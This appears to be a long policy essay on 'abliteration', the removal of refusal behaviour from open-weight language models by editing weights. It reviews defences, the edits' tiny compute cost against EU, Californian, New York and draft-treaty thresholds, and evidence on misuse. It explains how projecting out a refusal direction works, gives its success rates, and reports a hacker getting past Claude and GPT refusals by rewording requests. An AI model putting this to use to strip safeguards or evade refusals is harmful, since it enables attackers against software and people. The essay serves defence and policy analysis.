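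Unfinished replies can also be miscounted as refusals. Shi and colleagues found that the length limit cut off 21 of the original model's 100 replies to a set of harmless requests. Counting these as refusals would have raised the measured refusal rate from 5% to 26%.

The choice of requests can reverse a comparison between models. The study of five pairs used 972 requests. Its author assembled 200 of them, all for malicious code, and took the other 772 from public collections. After direction-based edits, Gemma 4's refusal rate was 49 percentage points higher than Gemma 2's on the malicious-code requests but 7 points lower on the public ones. Across all 972 requests, Gemma 4's rate was slightly higher.

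A reply that isn't a refusal may still be harmless or useless. In the main part of the study, a second classifier judged about 75% of the edited models' non-refusals to be harmful. The rest could include evasive answers and answers to questions that weren't very dangerous. A reply labeled harmful may still contain instructions that don't work. Researchers can test software attacks by running them in isolation, but they can't safely test instructions for a weapon, so they have to rely on experts or on related questions that are safe to ask.

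### Training refusals that survive an edit

Standard robustness tests often leave out weight edits. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 might resist manipulative prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. CAISI also said that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well the model resists such prompts. Several groups have tried to make these safeguards harder to get around by changing how models learn to refuse.

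One defence, proposed by Abu Shairah and colleagues in 2025, is to train models on longer refusals. If a model always declines with a short, formulaic sentence, a single direction can capture much of the difference between refusing and answering. Longer refusals spread the refusal signal over many tokens. Young reports that this reduced the success rate of abliteration from 70–80% to under 10%. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that when refusals began in more varied ways, the changes they caused in the model's activations were less concentrated, and removing a single direction had less effect.

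*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* suggests that varied openings might explain why the newer OLMo model resisted direction-based edits, but the study did not measure how concentrated the model's refusal signal was. The newer model had no visible advantage against ARA, a different kind of edit. After ARA, it refused 11% of harmful requests, and the older model refused 13%.

A second defence trains the model to refuse while its refusal direction, r, is removed. In the earlier example, r was (0.6, 0.8), and the average vectors were (5, 6) for harmful requests and (2, 2) for harmless ones. Removing r turns both averages into (0.32, −0.24), so they no longer differ. Further training with r removed can reduce the model's error only if the model represents the difference along another direction. For example, it might shift harmful requests by (0.8, −0.6), which removing r leaves unchanged because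 it is at right angles to r. With r removed, the harmful average would then be (1.12, −0.84), which later layers can distinguish from the harmless average of (0.32, −0.24).

An attacker can then compute a new direction from the retrained model. In the example, the new difference in means is (3.8, 3.4), and removing it would make the two averages equal again. The defence therefore works only if one recomputed direction doesn't capture the whole signal, for instance because later layers rebuild it. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* summarizes two experiments of this type. In Llama 3 8B, training against removal of the direction cut that attack's success rate from 53% to 10%. Fine-tuning with the direction removed at random trained models to rebuild their refusals and cut attack success by about 95%.

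Other defences mislead the attacker. One adds decoy directions so that the attacker miscalculates the refusal direction, which reduced the success of an automated weight edit on Llama 3 8B from 89% to 18%. Another lets the attacker remove refusals but trains the model to give mostly false answers to hazardous questions. Counting refusals would therefore overstate how dangerous the edited model is.

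Some defences that their developers presented as tamper-resistant have failed when researchers tried other kinds of attack.

### Building safety into pre-training

Safety-focused pre-training changes the text a model first learns from, before any refusal training. Agnihotri and colleagues tested six versions of a model with 1.7 billion weights that differed in their pre-training text. The measures included keeping only text that a classifier rated as safe, rewriting unsafe passages as educational or cautionary ones, tagging harmful content, and adding dialogues with refusals. Combining several measures is meant to spread information about safety more widely through the model, so that removing one direction leaves more of it in place.

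Each version received 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after an edit that removed a direction at run time. The version with filtered and rewritten text but no tags or refusal dialogues refused more harmful prompts than any other version before the edit, but answered many of them afterward. The version that combined all the measures still refused most harmful prompts after the edit and changed the least.

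The edit in this experiment may have been too weak to show how robust the combination is. Qwen 3, an ordinary model included for comparison, lost no refusals either. Yet Young found that an automated search reduced the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen 3 to 25 refusals in 100 harmful requests, and the phrase count used to measure this tends to overstate refusals. A stronger edit might also have broken the pre-trained safeguards. The result is for a 1.7-billion-weight model and may not carry over to large ones.

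Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data protects against misuse without relying on refusals. If a model never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous, removing its refusals won't reveal how. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of such material. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with earlier defences added after pre-training, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning is a harder test of this defence than abliteration, because it can teach a model new facts.

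O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering also requires developers to identify the dangerous material in advance and remove it without losing useful knowledge. That is more practical for specialized facts about pathogens than for cyberattacks, which draw heavily on ordinary programming skills. Filtering cannot protect a model that was already trained on the dangerous material and whose weights have been published.

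## How current laws and draft agreements treat these edits

Most rules on advanced AI apply only above a certain amount of training computation, measured in FLOP. An edit that removes refusals falls below these thresholds by factors of millions or billions. Some of the rules also have a second test, based on how much a model has changed, which could cover such an edit.

### The cost of an edit in FLOP

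In a forward pass, a model multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight for every token. Suppose someone computes a refusal direction for a model with 32 billion weights by running 512 requests of 100 tokens each, or 51,200 tokens in total:

2 × 32 billion × 51,200 ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

An H100 chip running at its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second would need a little over three seconds. The projection formula then takes four operations per edited weight: a multiplication and an addition to find the amount along r, and a multiplication and a subtraction to remove it. Even editing all 32 billion weights would add only about 0.004% to the total.

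The table compares this amount of compute with thresholds in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), and SB 53, a California law on the largest AI models.

| Threshold | FLOP | Multiple of the edit's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty: monitoring of training runs | 10²² | 3 million |
| EU: modifying a general-purpose model of unknown training cost | 3.3 × 10²² | 10 million |
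| Draft treaty: ban on further training of an existing model | 10²³ | 30 million |
| Draft treaty: ban on any training run | 10²⁴ | 300 million |
| EU: the same, for a model with "systemic risk" | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 billion |
| SB 53: definition of a frontier model | 10²⁶ | 30 billion |

An automated search uses more compute because it tests many versions of the edit, but it still falls below every threshold in the table. A deliberately high estimate is 1,000 trials of 1,000 requests each, with 500 tokens for each request and reply combined. That is 500 million tokens, or 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If a second model of the same size read and judged every reply, the total would double to 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 150 times below the lowest threshold.

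Small fine-tuning runs fall below the thresholds too. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass, which computes the gradient. Fine-tuning the same model for ten passes over 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs of 500 tokens each would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 100,000 times less than 10²². A compute threshold of this size therefore misses low-compute ways of removing safeguards, whether or not they involve training. Deleting a treaty's non-learning exemption would not bring these edits under control if the treaty kept such a threshold.

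Drafters could not solve the problem by lowering the compute threshold either. Reading 51,200 tokens takes the same amount of compute whether the purpose is to find a refusal direction or to summarize a short book, so a limit low enough to cover the edit would also cover a few seconds of ordinary use.

The European Commission chose compute as "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" because developers can estimate it fairly easily and it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the resulting model's capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training. Both arguments are about capability and give no reason to expect compute to track the loss of safeguards.

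### Who becomes responsible for a modified model in the EU

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Systemic risks are those specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can designate other models.

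The EU AI Act does not specify when a person who modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version. The European Commission's guidelines limit this to people whose changes significantly affect how general or capable the model is, or how much systemic risk it poses. As a rough indicator of such a change, the guidelines use compute: the modification must have taken more than a third of the amount that went into training the original model.

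For example, training a model with 32 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens took about 6 × 32 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A third of that is 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP, so fine-tuning the whole model would meet the criterion only with more than 3.3 trillion tokens. The edit in the earlier example used about 200 million times less compute than the criterion requires. If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold under the guidelines is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others.

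The two tests can give opposite results for an edit that removes refusals. Suppose a model with systemic risk can build working cyberattacks but refuses most requests to do so. Removing the refusals hardly changes the model's generality or capabilities, but it lets many more people use the model for attacks, which is arguably a significant change in systemic risk. On this reading, the editor becomes a provider under the general test, even though the edit uses a billion times less compute than the threshold in the compute criterion.

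The guidelines do not settle which test prevails in such a case. They call the compute figure "indicative", which implies that it is evidence of a significant change rather than the definition of one, and they call for case-by-case assessment. But in a separate Q&A, the European Commission says that modifiers rarely become providers and presents the one-third compute figure as the condition for becoming one. A hobbyist who relied on that page would conclude that abliterating a model could never make them a provider. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

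The guidelines' justification for the criterion supports the broader reading. They say that a modification using so much compute can be expected to change the model significantly. That is a reason to count large modifications, but it doesn't imply that small ones are insignificant. The guidelines also say that the original provider of a model with systemic risk cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. But any company that has published weights since 2024 could foresee that someone would use abliteration to remove the refusals. One could therefore argue that the original provider should be responsible for the edit as part of its own risk assessment, and that the Act doesn't need to make the editor a provider.

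In another official answer, the European Commission says that safety measures can reduce a model's systemic risk to an acceptable level, but generally do not change whether the model presents systemic risk. A company therefore cannot escape the extra duties by showing that its model refuses dangerous requests. An editor might argue in defence that deleting refusals likewise does not create systemic risk. This argument seems weak where the original model already has systemic risk, because the question for a modified model is whether the risk has changed significantly, and an existing risk can go from acceptable to unacceptable.

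The defence is stronger for models below the systemic-risk threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took roughly 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, half the threshold, according to figures cited by Scher and colleagues. Unless the Commission designated it as a systemic-risk model, the law would treat it as having no systemic risk that an edit could change. Someone who edited it and left its abilities intact would probably not become a provider.

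### What counts as compute, and what counts as the market

The criterion fits edits without training poorly, as the guidelines' rules for counting compute show. Training compute means the operations that contribute directly to updating a model's parameters. For a model with systemic risk, it also includes other work that improves the model's capabilities, such as generating private training data. Providers may leave out "purely diagnostic" work, such as evaluations, that does not improve capabilities.

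The forward passes that produce a refusal direction arguably contribute directly to a parameter update, since the direction goes into the update formula. The trials in an automated search are harder to classify. Each trial evaluates an edited model, which sounds diagnostic, but the results determine the final weights. Under the guidelines, if a developer generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. By analogy, rejected trials would count too. But these amounts of compute are too small to affect whether an edit meets the criterion.

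The counting rules could matter for merging. When a developer creates a model by combining existing weights, the guidelines say that the cumulative total for models with systemic risk should include the compute used to train those weights. If this also applied to the compute "used for the modification", merging a chat model with another large model might exceed one third of the original's compute, even though the merge itself takes only a few minutes of arithmetic. Someone could then become a provider by making a merge that kept every refusal, but would not become one by removing the refusals with a projection. The guidelines don't explain how to count two models that share a pre-training run, as a chat model and its base model do.

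Even if an edit met the test, provider duties apply only to models placed on the EU market, which means supplying them in the course of a commercial activity. The supply can be free of charge, and uploading a model to a public repository can qualify, but a person who edits and uses a model at home does not supply it to anyone. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese business news site, criticizes a related gap in the Act, whose definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. This leaves it unclear what duties apply to a dangerous model that a laboratory is still testing.

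The duties would also do little about the safeguards of a smaller model. A modifier's obligations cover only the modification. If the model has no systemic risk and its licence and documentation meet the Act's conditions for open-source release, the modifier is exempt from most documentation duties and mainly needs a copyright policy and a summary of training content. For an abliterated model, that summary might describe a few hundred example requests. The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the guidelines presume that the modified version does too. The modifier would have to notify the Commission and then assess and reduce the risks, which would be hard to reconcile with publishing a version meant to answer harmful requests.

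The Commission expects few modifications to meet the compute criterion at present and says its approach may change. The Digital Omnibus, the main amendment to the Act in 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, among other changes, but the law firm Mayer Brown's summary in *EU AI Act News* (2026) mentions no new test for modified general-purpose models. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models on 2 August 2026, and its early enforcement has concentrated on the largest developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, including how they have changed their safety practices.

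### Measuring a change in behaviour instead of compute

The EU's Joint Research Centre, which gives the Commission scientific advice, published an outside study, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025). It proposes two ways to judge how much a modified model's behaviour differs from the original's. A regulator could test both models and measure the difference, or estimate it from features of the modification, such as its cost, the amount of data used or the number of weights changed.

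For direct measurement, they prefer to compare capability profiles, which are lists of scores for broad abilities. The difference between two profiles is the sum of the differences between their scores:

d = |original score 1 − modified score 1| + |original score 2 − modified score 2| + …

Suppose a model has scores of 3.0, 4.0, 2.5 and 5.0 in four areas, and an edited version has 3.0, 4.0, 2.5 and 4.9. The total difference is 0.1. If fine-tuning raised two of the original scores by one point each, the total difference would be 2. A regulator would choose a threshold above which the modified model counts as new. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not propose one, because they regard choosing it as a policy decision.

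This measure would usually miss abliteration. For example, the projection edit that removed most of GLM-5.3-Flash's refusals barely changed its scores on knowledge and mathematics tests. Under a capability profile built from such tests, the two versions would count as practically the same model.

The alternative is to compare the two models' answers to individual questions. The study suggests a measure called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, which compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how accurate each one is:

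agreement score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 1 means that the models always make the same choice, and 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that the result depends heavily on the choice of questions, which lets a regulator look for changes in a specific area. A regulator could test refusals this way, but the correction for chance causes a problem. Suppose the original model refuses ten out of ten harmful requests, refusal counts as the correct answer, and the edited model refuses one. The models agree on one request in ten. The expected agreement is also one in ten, because a model that always refuses agrees with any other model as often as the other model refuses. The score is therefore (0.1 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 0. If the edited model still refused nine requests, the score would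 be (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9), which is also 0. The score is the same whether the edited model has lost a few refusals or almost all of them, a difference that is obvious from the refusal rates.

Pacchiardi and colleagues recognize the general problem that a system's capabilities may stay the same while "its propensities (and hence risk) may have changed". They suggest adding a profile of propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. A refusal rate would fit into such a profile. They leave this idea for future work and consider it more relevant to deciding whether a model has systemic risk than whether it is a general-purpose model.

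In describing its second approach, the study warns that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them, so any estimate based on the size of a modification should account for whether it adds or removes them. A single compute threshold for every modification does not reflect this difference. The study recommends that, before a regulator relies on an indirect measure, researchers apply each common method at different strengths and measure the effect. Its list of methods, which it describes as incomplete, includes fine-tuning, unlearning, pruning and quantization but not directional ablation.

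The study classes steering a model through its activations with prompting and other techniques that leave the underlying model unmodified. A regulator who followed this classification would count an edit stored in the weights as a modification, but not the equivalent edit applied to activations at run time, even though Arditi and colleagues proved that the two can have identical effects.

### EU rules that refer to safeguards or compliance

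Other parts of EU law don't depend on compute. The Digital Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Mayer Brown, the ban covers both systems made for that purpose and systems placed on the market "without reasonable safety measures to prevent such creation". Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

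This ban is close to a rule about safety-relevant edits. Someone who removed an image generator's safeguards and marketed the result as an app could break it whatever method they used, and a regulator would not have to decide whether the edit counted as training. But the ban applies to a narrow range of content in images, video and audio, and it covers complete systems on the market or in use for the prohibited purpose. It would not cover a text model that no longer refused requests about weapons. Still, it shows that legislators can require safeguards against a specific harm without defining the technical method that might remove them.

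The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or border control, also include a test that does not depend on compute. A change counts as a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Removing safeguards from a high-risk system could meet this test if the system needed them to comply. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, stresses that frequent changes to a system can trigger new duties, for example when someone repurposes it for a high-risk use. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that the definition does not transfer directly to general-purpose models, because these models have no single intended purpose.

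### State laws in the United States

California's SB 1047 came closer than any of these EU rules to covering edits without training. The state legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered "derivatives" of those models, including copies with post-training modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning". The bill set no minimum compute for these modifications, so an abliterated copy of a covered model would have counted as a derivative however little compute the edit used.

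The bill placed its main duties on the developer of the original model, not on the person who edited it. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models and any derivatives from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon. A company planning to publish weights would have had to consider how easily others could remove the model's refusals. Supporters of open models objected that developers can't control what strangers do with a download. The bill would also not have covered many of the models in published experiments on abliteration. Training gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one-twentieth of the bill's compute threshold.

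SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but focuses on transparency. It counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. Huxiu describes this cumulative count as part of a wider move in state law towards regulating the training process. Counting an edit makes no practical difference, since adding 3.3 × 10¹⁵ operations to 10²⁶ changes the total by about one part in 30 billion.

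SB 53 has a second trigger that doesn't depend on the compute used for a change. A frontier developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law leaves the largest developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial. A company that removed the refusals from its own frontier model and released the result would struggle to argue that the change was minor. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained or started to train such a model, so an outsider who downloads and edits the weights has no duty to report anything.

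New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used the same figure of 10²⁶ operations and a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a larger one, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The legislature thus anticipated that developers could avoid a compute threshold by copying a larger model's capabilities cheaply. The distillation clause would not cover abliteration, which trains no new model and costs far less than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

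Illinois's law on AI safety measures expressly lists model development as one of its triggers, according to Huxiu. But the main disclosure duties in these state laws arise at deployment, and the laws oversee earlier stages only indirectly, through assessments of internal use and annual outside audits. Both tools are designed for companies that develop AI, and an auditor would be unlikely to notice an anonymous person editing a downloaded model.

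### Training runs and thresholds in the draft treaty

The draft by Scher and colleagues would require states to report training runs above 10²² FLOP in advance and get written approval from inspectors from the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. The draft counts any training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, so the 10²³ limit would apply to any edit to one of today's open models, if the edit counted as training at all.

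Article II defines a training run as a computational process that "optimizes an AI's parameters" using "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Its examples include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters". Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses, such as the size of a training step, rather than weights that the model learns.

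A plain projection along a ready-made direction probably falls outside this definition, which requires a method of search or learning. The person making the edit only applies a formula once, even though the result also solves an optimization problem. Subtracting a fixed multiple of a published task vector is outside the definition for the same reason, although the training run that produced the vector is inside it.

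An automated search over the edit's settings probably falls within the definition, because it is a hyperparameter search that produces new parameters. Whether a few hundred trials are "large-scale" is debatable, but the definition's examples are not exhaustive. Arbitrary-Rank Ablation falls within the definition more clearly, because it uses gradients to fit new weights.

Two cases are closer to the boundary of what counts as a training run. A developer who compares a short list of candidate directions performs a single round of search. A developer who learns a direction by gradient descent keeps the model's parameters frozen during that step, then applies the formula. Both are conducting a training run if the definition covers the whole procedure, but not if it covers only the step that changes the weights. Removing a direction at run time is outside the definition on any natural reading,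 since the parameters never change.

These distinctions would have no practical effect under Article IV. Parties may conduct training runs below 10²² FLOP without oversight or approval, so an edit would need neither, whether or not it counted as training. Even on the generous estimate given earlier, an automated search would use only about 1/150 of the limit.

The draft's whitelist of techniques would not prevent these edits either. A technical body would keep a list of approved AI methods, and inspectors at the training site would check that the code used nothing else. In principle, this handles new methods well, because developers could not use one until the technical body had approved it. However, the whitelist applies only to training runs above 10²² FLOP. Inspectors could refuse to approve an unlisted edit in a large monitored run, but the developer could make the same edit after the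 run, in a few seconds, as a separate operation.

The technical body could also ask for copies of a model during and after training, and pause a run that showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". This wording is broad enough to include a model's willingness to help with an attack. But these powers cover only runs above the monitoring threshold, and Article IV does not require a developer to preserve the behaviour that inspectors saw.

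The draft's general clauses do not fill the gap either. Parties promise not to engage in activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, and Article II defines "dangerous AI activities" as those that substantially increase the risk of someone creating it. Removing a model's refusals adds no new knowledge or skill, so in most cases it would be hard to describe as a step towards superintelligence. The technical body could propose new definitions, and in an emergency its director could immediately change the compute thresholds for up to thirty days. But no workable compute threshold would separate a three-second edit from ordinary use, so the body would need a definition based on something else.

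The omission fits the draft's purpose, which is to prevent superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say a halt would also help with the risk of misuse, and they list strong controls on misuse among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. They accept that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe through ordinary use, limits on training are not enough, and governments would also have to control inference, which would take more invasive measures. Removing such a model's refusals changes its weights, but the danger comes from what people then do with it at inference.

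## Whether an agreement on AI training should cover safeguard removal

A treaty written only to prevent superintelligence can reasonably leave out edits that remove refusals. The case for covering them in a broader agreement has three premises:

- The agreement aims partly to prevent people from misusing AI.
- Safeguards reduce the misuse of capable models.
- Some weight edits remove safeguards without any learning.

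If all three premises are true, an unconditional exemption for methods that involve no learning permits something the agreement is meant to prevent. Opponents can deny that the agreement is meant to prevent misuse, or that safeguards protect much if anyone can remove them. They can also accept all three premises and argue that governments should control the release of weights instead.

The premise about edits has the best support. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, in which abliteration cut scores on three public refusal tests from about 90% to between 2% and 12%. Some methods of removing refusals use search or gradients, but the premise only requires that others don't, and plain projection with a ready-made direction uses neither.

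The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the agreement would cover these edits if it had no exemption. An agreement with a compute threshold like those in current drafts would cover neither them nor small fine-tuning runs that have the same effect. Narrowing the exemption would therefore not be enough, and the argument, if it works, supports a rule against removing safeguards by any method.

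### Agreements about capability and agreements about misuse

An agreement that aims only to stop models from becoming more capable could exempt the removal of refusals, because it adds no knowledge or skill. Covering it would give inspectors more to check. It would also add a second purpose to the treaty, making it harder to negotiate, because governments that agree nobody should build superintelligence may disagree about which requests a model should refuse.

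A halt to new development leaves existing models in use, so governments need some rule about misuse. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, people could keep running today's open models throughout the halt, and misuse of those models would make up a growing share of the remaining risk. This is the best argument for covering safeguard removal in the agreement, but governments could instead put the rule in a separate treaty or in national law.

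Refusals could also help limit AI capability. If an agreement required developers to train their models to refuse to help with banned AI research, anyone who removed those refusals would gain a capable assistant for a secret project. That would undermine the treaty's central purpose. This argument applies only to an agreement with this requirement.

Drafters of a treaty meant only to limit AI capabilities therefore have good reasons to leave these edits out, as long as they don't present the treaty as protection against misuse. If an agreement does promise that protection, the main question is how much the safeguards helped prevent misuse before they were removed.

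### What removable safeguards are worth

Removing refusals is cheap, even for a large model. Vonk puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200, which a criminal group or a government could easily pay. On this view, the refusals in an open model never prevented a serious attacker from using the model's abilities, so an agreement that protected them would add very little security.

Safeguards can fail even when nobody has removed them. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies using two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, by presenting the work as an authorized security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker got past every objection by rewording. Uren concludes that a model cannot distinguish legitimate security work from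 crime without knowing the user's intent, and that governments should focus on making computer systems more secure.

That problem is worse for hacking than for some other kinds of misuse. Security professionals ask for working exploits every day, but very few people have a good reason to ask a chatbot for a nerve agent recipe. A model can refuse nearly all requests for such recipes with little effect on honest users, so these refusals may be more useful than Uren's example suggests.

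A low price also doesn't mean everyone can make the edit. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip safeguards themselves, but worries that free distribution puts the results in front of everyone else. Suppose 1,000 people want a model's help with a crime, and 50 of them could edit the model. If those 50 keep their copies private, the refusals still hinder the other 950. Once one of the 50 uploads an edited copy, the refusals hinder only those who can't find it or can't run it. The example supports a rule aimed at distribution, but such a rule would achieve little if it missed even one popular copy.

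There is some evidence that safeguards can stop attacks. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, the simple techniques that usually bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against safeguarded Claude models. But Anthropic hosts Claude itself, so this is better evidence for the safeguards of hosted systems than for refusals in a downloaded model.

Security specialists disagree about whether attackers prefer open or closed models. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, expects them to avoid relying on closed models, where dedicated teams monitor and block misuse, and to prefer open models with the safety training removed. If so, the safeguards on closed models deter attackers, and edits to open models give them an alternative. The hacker in Uren's account, who used closed models for over 1,000 sessions, is a counterexample, though a single case doesn't show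 what most attackers do. Saxe does not conclude that governments should restrict open models, arguing that defenders gain more from wide access because they outnumber attackers and have more computing power.

Evidence about actual harm is also unsettled. In early October 2026, the AI researcher Lambert argued that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. A rush of disclosures of critical software flaws, which some called "Black October", followed later that month. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stands by the argument but is "nervous about it". Lambert notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. For example, the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from visitors using Firefox, but an attacker would still have needed to get people to visit the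 page. A rise in disclosures may reflect defenders' work as well as attackers', and it cannot show how much edited models contributed.

The premise about safeguards is therefore only partly true. Refusals in open-weight models probably stop some casual and unskilled users, especially where edited copies are hard to find, but there is little reason to think they stop capable attackers.

### How far open models trail closed ones

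How much those refusals matter depends partly on what open models can do. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures this by matching each open model with the closed models that perform about as well and comparing their release dates. Its tests included 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The US government made a similar comparison in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

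| Open model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

AISI had found a wider gap in 2025. It regards the network simulations as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there were fewer of them and they have no active defenders. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one long simulation cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

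AISI warned that these results could not predict whether open models would match Claude Mythos Preview's large jump in ability in April 2026. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, succeeded almost as often as Mythos Preview on the browser exploit test described earlier. The gap was again about four months, although this estimate rests on a few tests by a competitor.

AISI describes the gap as time to prepare. Organizations with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview for this purpose. According to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

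Removing refusals affects whether a new ability reaches the public with refusals in place, not how quickly open models catch up. If refusals in open models were hard to remove, defenders would have more time before unskilled attackers could use the models. At present, refusals add very little time, at least for cyberattacks. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers tried again.

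A rule that only prohibits removing safeguards is harder to justify if developers can still publish capable models with weak safeguards or none. Nobody would need to edit a model that already complies with harmful requests. An agreement that covered edits but set no standard for the original safeguards would also give developers a reason to train fewer refusals, since their users would then be less likely to break the agreement.

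### Edited models in circulation

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to Stokel-Walker. Anyone who wants an edited model can therefore find one without knowing how to make it. Uploaders choose the tags themselves, and the count doesn't measure how well each edit works, how capable the models are or how many people use them.

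Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals does not necessarily violate this policy, because its maker may have had no such purpose. Hugging Face has also enforced the policy unevenly. In early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that the uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. It left up other edited models from the same uploader, including another version of GLM-5.3 that reportedly refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests, and similarly advertised models from other uploaders. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only that one.

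The removal suggests that the platform reacted to the advertising, since the edited weights in the two versions of GLM-5.3 may differ very little. An uploader could avoid such a policy by changing the description. A treaty rule based on a model's stated purpose could be avoided the same way.

People can also buy access to an edited model without downloading anything. On 31 August 2026, Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, California, launched a hosted model based on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released that month. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that the company removed the refusals by orthogonalization, another name for projecting out a direction. The company advertises the model for offensive security work that other models decline, but says its models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm.

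The company's website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists security teams, content moderators, researchers and defence contractors as intended customers. The company also offers them a filter, separate from the weights, that can allow, refuse, rewrite, redact or escalate each request under rules the customer sets. One business could therefore run an edited model with stricter controls than the original had, while another customer could choose much looser ones.

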